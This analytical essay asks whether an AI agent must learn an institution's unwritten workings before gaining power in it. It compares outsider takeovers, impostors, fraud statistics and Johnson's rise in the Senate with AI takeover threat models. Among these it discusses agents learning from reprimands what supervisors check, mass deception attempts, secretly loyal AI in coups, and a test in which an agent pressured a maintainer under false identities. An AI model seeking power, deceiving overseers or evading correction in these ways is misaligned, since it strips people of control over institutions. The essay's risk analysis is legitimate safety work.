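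The judges were mostly deciding whether DOGE had the legal right to act, not whether its staff understood the agencies. Officials who did understand them had limited power to resist people with the president's support. *The Washington Post* reported, for example, that the Treasury's most senior career official left at the end of January after a dispute over access to the payment systems.

DOGE is only one case, and an unusual one. Its leaders wanted rapid cuts and may have accepted damage that other managers would have tried to avoid. A more patient team with the same authority might have done less damage, even if it knew just as little at the start.

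### Control, disruption and running things well

"Gaining power through an institution" can mean taking control of it, disrupting it, or running it well. These cases suggest that the three require very different amounts of local knowledge. Taking control means getting the institution to treat your decisions as its own. Disrupting it means stopping or damaging what it does. Running it well means keeping it working at least as reliably as before, including in unusual cases.

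| Aim | What it needs most | Local knowledge required | Time in these cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking control | Formal authority and staff who comply | Little, since staff can supply it | Often days or weeks |
| Disrupting | Control over money, jobs or computer systems | Little, unless the damage has to be selective | Weeks at USAID |
| Running it well | Staff who know the work and are willing to do it | A lot, though the person in charge needs only part of it | Up to about two and a half years for Gabarro's managers |

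Selective disruption is harder than indiscriminate disruption because it requires knowing what to leave alone. Anyone with authority over an agency can dismiss 300 people, but dismissing only those whose work nobody needs requires knowing what each employee does. An outsider who doesn't care which parts of an institution break can therefore act much sooner than one who does.

Control can also be partial. A mayor can replace a head teacher in a day and still be unable to change how teachers behave in the classroom. Heclo's appointees had all the formal powers of their office but depended on officials to turn decisions into action. More knowledge and better relationships gave them more control, so the first premise of the sceptical argument is partly true even for people with authority.

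We can learn little from these cases about an AI agent without authority. The order that created DOGE instructed agency heads to open their systems, and a new chief executive can demand an explanation from anyone in the company. An agent could be in a similar position if a director let it approve spending and told staff to answer its questions. Otherwise it would have to get authority some other way, and people who enter institutions by deception are a better comparison.

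These outsiders could also rely on staff who already knew the work, at least until they dismissed the staff. An agent that replaced those staff would lose that help, so before they left it would need to learn what they knew.

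## Comparing with impostors and fraudsters

Impostors start without inside knowledge or real authority, so their cases help show how far an agent could get if nobody had put it in charge. Their stories may be unreliable, since many of the details come from people who made a living by deception.

### An afternoon in Köpenick

On 16 October 1906, Wilhelm Voigt, a 57-year-old shoemaker with a long prison record, put on a second-hand captain's uniform and ordered ten passing soldiers to follow him. They took a train to Köpenick, near Berlin, and occupied the town hall. Voigt had the mayor and treasurer arrested for corruption, took 4,002 marks from the treasury and disappeared.

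He knew how people expected an officer to behave, but nothing suggests that he knew how this town hall worked. The soldiers supplied the force, and the local police kept order when he told them to. His control of the building ended the same day, and a telephone call to his supposed superiors would almost certainly have ended it sooner. Police caught him ten days later because a former cellmate who knew about the plan informed on him. He got four years in prison, but the Kaiser pardoned him in 1908.

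### A ship's doctor and a psychiatrist

Ferdinand Demara, an American, posed as a monk, a psychologist and a prison official, among other things. During the Korean War he served as a ship's doctor on a Canadian destroyer under the name of a real surgeon, whose qualifications gave him his standing. He had trained as a medical assistant in the US Navy and reportedly learned other techniques from textbooks. Someone on board recommended him for a commendation, and several months later word came back that he was an impostor. The Canadian navy sent him home, and he faced no charges.

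Demara came closer to lasting influence in Maine, where he joined a Catholic teaching order under a false name and founded a college for it. The college eventually became Walsh University, but the order didn't put him in charge, and he left in 1951. According to his biographer, Robert Crichton, Demara believed that every organisation has unused power that a newcomer can take without making enemies. He preferred to start something new rather than rise through an existing committee. If that account is right, he partly avoided the need for local knowledge, because a new body has few unwritten customs to learn. However, much of what people know about Demara comes from his own accounts.

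Gert Postel, a German who had trained as a postman, got a job as a public health doctor in Flensburg in 1982 under a false name. He kept it for about half a year, until he lost an identity card with his real name on it. In 1995 he used his real name to apply for a senior post at a psychiatric hospital in Saxony and beat nearly 40 other applicants. He held the post for more than a year and a half, got good reviews and turned down a promotion. Then a colleague recognised him from Flensburg. A court sentenced him to four years in prison in 1999.

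Postel had picked up the language of psychiatry and had some experience of medical workplaces. His appointment gave him formal standing, and his colleagues presumably supplied much of the medical knowledge. He had real power over patients, one of whom said he had threatened to move her to a secure unit when she challenged his methods.

Postel presented his success as proof that psychiatry is hollow, but it could also mean that bad treatment is hard to notice, or that nobody checked his qualifications properly. He also had time to learn. Bidwell's outside hires needed about two years to catch up, so by the end Postel may have known the hospital nearly as well as a genuine newcomer would have. His case shows that an outsider can get in without inside knowledge, but it doesn't show that he could have stayed without acquiring any.

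Demara and Postel also lacked professional training, but the argument about AI concerns a different gap. A current language model has far more medical knowledge than either man had. It is more likely to lack familiarity with a particular ward's habits, along with a body and a licence.

### The impostor who mostly wasn't

Frank Abagnale is more famous than any of these men, largely because of the book and film *Catch Me If You Can*. He claimed that between the ages of 16 and 21 he had worked as an airline pilot, a hospital doctor and a state prosecutor, and had cashed $2.5 million in bad cheques.

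Journalists began to find problems with Abagnale's story in 1978. The hospital had never had the night shift that he said he supervised, and Louisiana's bar association found no sign that he had taken its exam. In *The Greatest Hoax on Earth* (2020), Alan Logan used prison records to show that Abagnale was in a New York prison from July 1965 to December 1968, when he was supposedly committing his most famous frauds. His federal conviction was for forging ten airline pay cheques worth less than $1,500 in total.

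One of his real impostures ended quickly. After his release from prison he moved to Louisiana and posed as a pilot, but university staff there realized he was lying. A minister who had befriended him exposed him with a single enquiry to the airline he claimed to work for, and police arrested him less than eight weeks after his release.

The records mostly show that Abagnale was a petty thief who kept getting caught. His own account is therefore poor evidence that a teenager with no inside knowledge could work undetected in a hospital and a prosecutor's office.

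### Money by email

Official fraud figures are better evidence because they cover thousands of cases. In business email compromise, a criminal poses as someone the victim trusts, such as an executive or a supplier, and gets the victim to send money. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 24,768 complaints of this fraud in 2025, with reported losses of $3.05 billion, or about $123,000 per complaint.

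The report also counts complaints that mention AI. The table compares these with all complaints for four types of fraud.

| Type | All complaints | All losses | AI-related complaints | AI-related losses | AI share of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | $3.05 billion | 135 | $30.3 million | 1.0% |
| Government impersonation | 32,424 | $798 million | 260 | $7.1 million | 0.9% |
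| Employment | 24,688 | $363 million | 691 | $12.6 million | 3.5% |
| Investment | 72,984 | $8.65 billion | 4,356 | $632 million | 7.3% |

The AI shares are probably too low, because they depend on what victims noticed and reported. The FBI says that many victims of investment scams don't realise how far AI may be involved. Email fraud that involved AI cost more per complaint, about $224,000, but 135 complaints are too few to draw a firm conclusion from, and victims of large frauds may be more likely to notice AI because they investigate more thoroughly. A complaint that mentions AI also doesn't show that an AI agent ran the fraud, since a person may have used a chatbot to polish an email.

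These losses show that outsiders can get institutions to release a lot of money without holding a position there, but not how little inside knowledge is enough. Some of these criminals have broken into an employee's mailbox, where old messages can reveal how the firm handles payments. In those cases the fraudster got local knowledge from digital records instead of from years of work. The figures also leave out failed attempts, so they can't be used to calculate a success rate.

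### Remote workers under false names

North Korea has placed people in remote technology jobs at American companies under false identities, with help from people in the United States. These workers stay inside the institution, unlike someone who sends a fraudulent email.

The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* describes a scheme that lasted several years, reached more than 100 companies, used the stolen identities of at least 80 Americans and brought in over $5 million. Fortune (2025) reports that Christina Chapman kept workers' company laptops at her home as part of another scheme, which prosecutors said involved more than 300 companies and about $17 million.

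Both cases come to roughly $50,000 to $55,000 per company. At a salary of $100,000 a year, that would be about six months' wages. Actual lengths of employment must have varied widely, and some companies may have hired more than one of these workers. A federal indictment in Georgia, announced in June 2025, alleges that cryptocurrency companies hired two of these men, one in December 2020 and the other in May 2021, and that together they stole more than $900,000 in February and March 2022, after their employers had come to trust them with access to the funds. If so, each had been in his job for at least nine months.

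That is long enough to learn a lot about a workplace, so these cases resemble ordinary on-the-job learning more than Voigt's raid. The companies had also given the workers logins, tasks and colleagues to ask, as they would for any new hire. The deception was about who the workers were, and many did the work they were paid for.

AI seems to have helped with the general part of the job. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that North Korean workers had used Claude to get and keep jobs at large American companies. Some appeared unable to write basic code or communicate professionally in English without it. Anthropic based this on its own usage records, which can't have shown everything the workers did elsewhere. The FBI describes job applicants who used altered or possibly AI-generated voices in online interviews. It says the aim generally appears to be access to private computer networks, so the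 reported losses from employment fraud are a poor measure of the harm.

Besides collecting wages, some of these workers have taken confidential data and extorted their employers, according to the Justice Department. But the published cases don't describe anyone who rose to run a company or set its policy. The workers also depended on helpers in the United States, and the Justice Department counted eight sentences for them in five months.

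### How persuasive and convincing AI is

Experiments on persuasion suggest that AI could at least match people at some of the talking impostors do. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate an assigned topic online with either a person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic personal details about its opponent, such as age and political affiliation, it was more persuasive than a human debater in 64% of the cases where the two differed. Without those details, it did about as well as people. Someone could supply such details in a few lines of text.

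Impersonation has also become easier. Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid reported in 2025 that listeners thought an AI copy of a voice was the same person as the original about 80% of the time. The listeners recognised a copied voice as artificial only about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

These results come from volunteers who had little at stake. A small change of opinion about school uniforms doesn't show that someone would approve a payment, and an employee who doubts a voice on the phone can hang up and call back. Newer models are likely to be more persuasive than GPT-4, but a finance clerk who needs two signatures may be unable to pay, however persuasive the caller is. In a 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent used false identities to pressure a software maintainer, who refused.

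### The impostors nobody hears about

Famous impostors are a badly biased sample of impostors. Suppose 1,000 people try to get a job with false credentials. Employers turn away 900 of them and catch 90 more within a week, and hardly anyone writes about those 990. The other ten last more than a year. Five of them are eventually exposed and become famous, and the other five are never found out. Someone who reads only about the five famous cases will think that impostors usually last more than a year, when only 1% do in this example.

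The same bias affects the reasons for getting caught. A cellmate informed on Voigt, a commendation drew attention to Demara, and Postel lost a card and later met an old colleague. None of them was exposed by ignorance of how the place worked. But people who gave themselves away by such ignorance on the first morning had no career to write about, so these cases don't show that it doesn't matter.

Impostors who were never detected may have achieved more than the known ones. One who learned an institution thoroughly and never made enemies might have held power there for decades. Nobody knows how many have, so the known cases don't set an upper limit on what deception can achieve.

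Even so, these cases support a fairly firm conclusion that people with little inside knowledge have repeatedly got into institutions or got money out of them, usually where someone accepted a uniform, a certificate or an email without checking it. This counts against the premise that all power through an institution requires knowing how it works. The evidence about lasting power is much weaker. Voigt controlled the town hall for part of a day. Postel kept his position longer, but lost it as soon as a colleague recognised him. Demara's longest-lasting post was as a hospital chaplain in California late in life. When his past came out, he kept the job because the chief of staff had become a close friend and vouched for him, a kind of trust that takes time to earn.

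An AI agent could make far more attempts than these men. If one attempt in 2,000 succeeded, a person making one a day would succeed about once every five and a half years, while software making 10,000 a day would succeed about five times a day. The extra attempts help a thief, who can try a different company each time and needs only a few to pay. They are less useful to someone who wants lasting power in a particular ministry or court, because each failed attempt may make the staff more suspicious.

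## Judging whether power inside an institution requires learning it first

Most known impostors eventually lost what they had gained, so a sceptic can still argue that lasting power inside an institution requires learning it first. The best evidence for this comes from people who learned an institution thoroughly and went on to run it.

### How Lyndon Johnson learned the Senate

Lyndon Johnson entered the US Senate in January 1949, when senators got their committee posts, and even their offices, largely by seniority. Four years later he led the Senate's Democrats. *Master of the Senate* (Caro, 2002) describes how he did it.

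Johnson began by finding people who knew the Senate. According to a review of the book in The Austin Chronicle (2002), he planned to befriend Bobby Baker, a young aide who could tell him its secrets, and to attach himself to Richard Russell of Georgia, its leading figure. He also made mistakes. Before taking his seat, he pressed Carl Hayden, whose committee allotted the offices, for an extra room. Hayden told him he didn't have "the seniority of a jackrabbit", according to The Nation's *The Great Societizer*.

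Johnson became deputy leader in 1951. In an interview for the LBJ Presidential Library (2025), Baker recalled that Johnson made a point of being on the Senate floor, where most senators hated to be, and listened to his colleagues' problems. Later, as majority leader, he decided when to call bills off the Calendar, the list of bills waiting to be considered. Caro describes senators watching him do this, knowing that only Johnson could call up their own bills. Caro also describes him going down a row of telephone booths in the cloakroom, lining up votes one senator at a time.

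Lyndon Johnson's deals are good evidence that power requires knowledge of the institution. To make them, he had to know what each of his 95 colleagues wanted and how badly, and no manual could have told him. Robert Caro's website credits Johnson with getting the first civil rights law since 1875 passed, partly by convincing southern senators that they had to let him make some progress. That was in 1957, after he had spent eight years in the Senate.

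Johnson's rise is weaker evidence that such knowledge comes only from long experience inside an institution. He had been in the House of Representatives since 1937 and had worked for a congressman before that, so a stranger to Congress would probably have needed longer. But Johnson learned a lot by asking. Baker, who had started work at the Senate in January 1943, said in another interview for the LBJ Presidential Library that he hadn't mastered his trade when Johnson arrived six years later. Even so, he knew enough to be useful to a new senator.

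Some of Johnson's methods weren't specific to the Senate. *The Years of Lyndon Johnson*, the Center for Excellence in Preaching's notes on Caro's book, describes him sitting lower than an older senator so that he could gaze up respectfully, a tactic that had served him well in college. He was also lucky that voters removed the Democratic leader and his deputy in 1950, and the next leader in 1952.

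The people who knew the Senate best could be wrong about it too. Time's *Sense & Sensitivity* reports that Russell used his influence to make Johnson leader in 1953, then warned him against putting promising new senators on the best committees ahead of more senior ones. Russell thought seniority was the Senate's most sensitive issue. Johnson gave the new senators those seats anyway and got away with it.

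Caro's account shows that local knowledge can bring power, but the example of one unusually talented politician can't show that such knowledge is necessary. Whether it is necessary depends on whether there are other ways to get power.

### Why intelligence isn't enough

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more general argument that helps the sceptic. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, and expect its largest effects to take decades. In a passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), they complain that the word "intelligence" mixes up capability and power. A model may be very capable and still have no way to make anything happen.

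*AI as Normal Technology* divides the spread of a technology into invention, innovation and diffusion. In Jotwell's example from law, a new language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and persuading law firms to adopt the tool is diffusion. The later *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* emphasizes the long chain of causes between better models and effects on society. On this view, a better model has no influence over a court or a ministry until somebody there uses it.

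A clever model might be powerless because it lacks local knowledge, but laws, budgets and caution can also delay adoption, even when everyone knows how the office works. Adoption isn't always slow. The share of large firms scaling up agents grew quickly in McKinsey's survey, although a firm can use many agents without letting them decide anything important.

If power depends more on position than on intelligence, an agent could also gain it by being appointed. Patel (2026), in *the mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, argues that power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to cooperate. In his example, Donald Trump is powerful because his authority comes from a government that hundreds of millions of people consider legitimate. Patel uses this argument to warn against equating a brilliant AI with a powerful one. But chief executives hired from outside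 and political appointees receive authority before they know the institution, so his account doesn't support the premise that gaining power in an institution requires learning it first.

Whether someone must learn an institution before gaining power in it depends on how they try to gain that power. An agent might rise from within, receive authority from the people in charge, work through people who already know the institution, or bypass the institution. The works on AI discussed below mostly concern future systems, and none reports an agent that has gained lasting control of an institution.

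### Rising from within

An agent could rise by doing useful work and being given more responsibility. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) thinks usefulness is a main reason people would deploy systems that later seek power. The systems he considers can make plans, understand what gaining power would achieve, and outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power. Nobody would deliberately deploy a system that obviously misbehaved, but people would find it hard to refuse one that did well in tests, especially if competitors were using it. He estimated about a 5% chance that such systems would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He called that figure highly unstable and later raised it to more than 10%.

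An agent can understand power in general without knowing that, in a particular office, the deputy makes the decisions and prefers a phone call. To gain power inside an institution, it would need a lot of this local knowledge, including whose support matters and what counts as overstepping. It would have to learn this from colleagues, old records and its own mistakes.

Colleagues would probably notice many of those mistakes, since they would see the agent's work every day. Hayden's snub left Johnson without a spare room, but an agent that overstepped might lose its access. Carlsmith calls early, detectable attempts to gain power "warning shots" and expects people to catch many of them. An agent also has a disadvantage that Johnson didn't, because if one copy misbehaves at one firm, the developer can withdraw or retrain the model everywhere.

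Correcting an agent also gives it information. Carlsmith points out that penalising a system for lying may only teach it to avoid lies that people would detect. In an office, each reprimand could likewise help an agent work out what supervisors check. Good behaviour after a warning would then be weak evidence that the agent had stopped trying to misbehave.

Opponents who know the institution better than the agent does can settle matters in person, leave it out of important discussions or persuade a director not to expand its role. The law also bars the agent from some positions, such as a seat in the Senate, however well it knows the senators.

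### Being given authority

An agent doesn't need to rise through an institution to gain power if managers hand decisions to it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could happen across society even if no AI seeks power. AI systems may become faster and better at decisions such as where to invest and which suppliers to use. Firms that insist on close human oversight would then lose business to those that don't. Governments would face similar pressure from rival states. Rulers might also prefer AI they can control to human officials, who can build their own power bases or refuse orders on principle.

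The institution supplies the knowledge the agent lacks, because its managers want the work done properly. They can have staff write skill files and answer the agent's questions. The agent's decisions take effect from the first day, though they may be bad at first.

Complaints, appeals and audits would reveal some of an AI's errors. A gradual change in the standards it applies would be harder to notice, because each decision might look reasonable. Kulveit and colleagues note that people can question officials about their decisions, but warn that an AI's decisions may be too complex to review without help from more AI.

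Experienced officials could still use their discretion to resist a bad policy, as political appointees have found. Kulveit and colleagues think this discretion helps keep governments responsive to what people want, and that it would shrink as AI replaced officials. They also expect firms to invest less in training people for work that AI may soon do. Long experience would still be valuable, but if the veterans retire and nobody takes their place, the agent may be the only one that has it, and may therefore know the office better than any opponent.

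An agent's power is borrowed as long as somebody else can do its work, because whoever delegated a decision can then take it back. An institution could check this by suspending its agents for a week each year and seeing whether the staff can manage.

The pressure to delegate may also be weaker than Kulveit and colleagues suppose. Carlsmith notes that drug companies compete hard without racing to the bottom on safety, possibly because of regulation and legal liability. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues from incentives and historical comparisons, and doesn't measure how much authority institutions have handed over to AI.

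### Working through people who already know the institution

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine how a small group could use AI to take over a country. When the plotters are a head of state or senior officers, they provide the local knowledge, and AI provides labour and strategic advice. The plotters would normally hold the power, unless the AI was secretly loyal to someone else or pursued its own aims.

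In the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson uses Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain how an ordinary military coup works. Soldiers don't want to fight one another, and they want to be on the winning side, so they will go along with a coup if they expect everyone else to.

1. The plotters seize a radio station and announce that senior generals support them.
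2. They occupy a few important buildings, which makes the announcement more believable.
3. Officers who hear no objections conclude that the others have accepted the new leaders, so they stay quiet too.

Plotters can also gather the top commanders, tell them that everyone in the room has agreed, and wait to see whether anyone objects. Davidson thinks a small part of the army can succeed this way even if most soldiers prefer the old government, because those soldiers don't know how many others agree with them.

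The plotters can't learn from a list of ranks which commanders the others watch or who is likely to speak up. They would discover a mistake very quickly, because one respected general who objects could show the rest that they aren't alone. Loyal officers who know the same people can phone them or broadcast a denial.

An agent without inside knowledge would have to get such people on its side. Carlsmith lists payment, promises, persuasion and coercion as ways an AI could obtain human labour. But someone still has to find the helpers, judge them and keep them loyal, and the sceptic can reply that this also takes local knowledge. Finding them may be fairly easy. Johnson, for example, knew to approach Baker because Baker already had a reputation for predicting votes.

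Judging people is harder, and the errors compound. Suppose a plan needs five officials, and choosing one wrong person would expose it. If a newcomer judges each person correctly 90% of the time, the chance of getting all five right is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. For a veteran who is right 98% of the time, it is 0.98⁵, or about 90%. The accuracy rates are invented, and the calculation assumes that the errors are independent.

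The need to keep helpers loyal also limits what a leader can do. Davidson said on AXRP that leaders who want to remove checks on their power currently need justifications that their supporters can rally behind. Capable enough AI could reduce the number of supporters they need. If agents did the work of three of the five officials, the newcomer would have to judge only two people and succeed 81% of the time.

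But those agents would need to know how to do the three officials' jobs. If much of that work depends on unwritten knowledge, the leader has only moved the problem from choosing helpers to training their replacements. Some roles may need very little unwritten knowledge. Davidson suggests that if a tenth of an automated army were secretly loyal to the plotters, they would only need the rest to do nothing during a constitutional crisis.

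### Going around the institution

Someone who can't learn how an institution works may be able to do without it. Patel expects automated firms to outcompete others in normal commercial ways, and thinks this is a better picture of the future than a single AI outthinking everyone. A new firm doesn't need to know how its competitor's clerks deal with a difficult supplier, because it can design its own procedures for agents from the start. It does need to understand its customers and the law, but customers have a reason to explain what they want, and most of the law is public.

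The firm's early mistakes would show up as lost sales, unpaid bills or complaints. If it failed, someone could start another. Established companies might use their knowledge of regulators and large buyers to delay the firm's licences or keep it off a list of approved suppliers, even if its service was better.

Governments can also come to need an institution less. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future state funded by taxes on AI profits with today's rentier states, which depend less on their citizens because their money comes largely from sources such as oil. A state funded by AI profits would have less need for tax officials' knowledge of how to get ordinary people to pay.

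A court or a ministry is much harder to bypass, because its power to give orders comes from law. Two companies can take a dispute to a private arbitrator, but if the loser refuses to pay, the winner needs a court to enforce the decision. In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) criticise writers who imagine that AI will simply dissolve human institutions.

Even people with overwhelming force may still need the institutions they pushed aside. Davidson mentions a coup in Ghana after which the military eventually handed back power because people in many parts of society were so dissatisfied. He thinks advanced AI could weaken this check by replacing people who refuse to cooperate. That would work only if the AI could do their jobs.

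### Where the sceptical argument holds

The premise that power requires knowledge doesn't specify who must have it. Somebody usually needs it, but on three of the four routes a manager or helper can have it, or nobody inside the institution needs it. The premise about long experience is too strong because people like Baker can pass on much of what they know. It is most convincing where the agent has to judge people or earn their trust.

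Law, distrust and controls on what agents may do could still keep them from gaining power by any route. Those obstacles would support the sceptic's conclusion even if agents knew everything about the institution. The table shows how far missing knowledge alone supports that conclusion.

| Route | Must the agent know the institution? | Is that knowledge unwritten? | Does it take long experience inside? | Would an inability to learn on the job stop the agent? | Does the argument go through? |
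|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising from within | Yes | Much of it | Often, though a good informant saves time | Probably, unless colleagues keep supplying what it lacks | Mostly |
| Being given authority | Not to make decisions, but to make them well | Partly, and managers can have staff write it down | Less if staff explain the work | No, though it might keep making mistakes | No for control, partly for running the place well |
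| Working through insiders | No, if they seek out the agent; otherwise it must choose them well | Mostly | Yes, but the insiders already have it | Only if it must recruit helpers or replace them | Partly, when the agent has to find helpers itself |
| Going around it | Not the old institution, but the rules for competing with it | Mostly written | Usually not | Usually not | No for many firms; courts and ministries are protected mainly by law |
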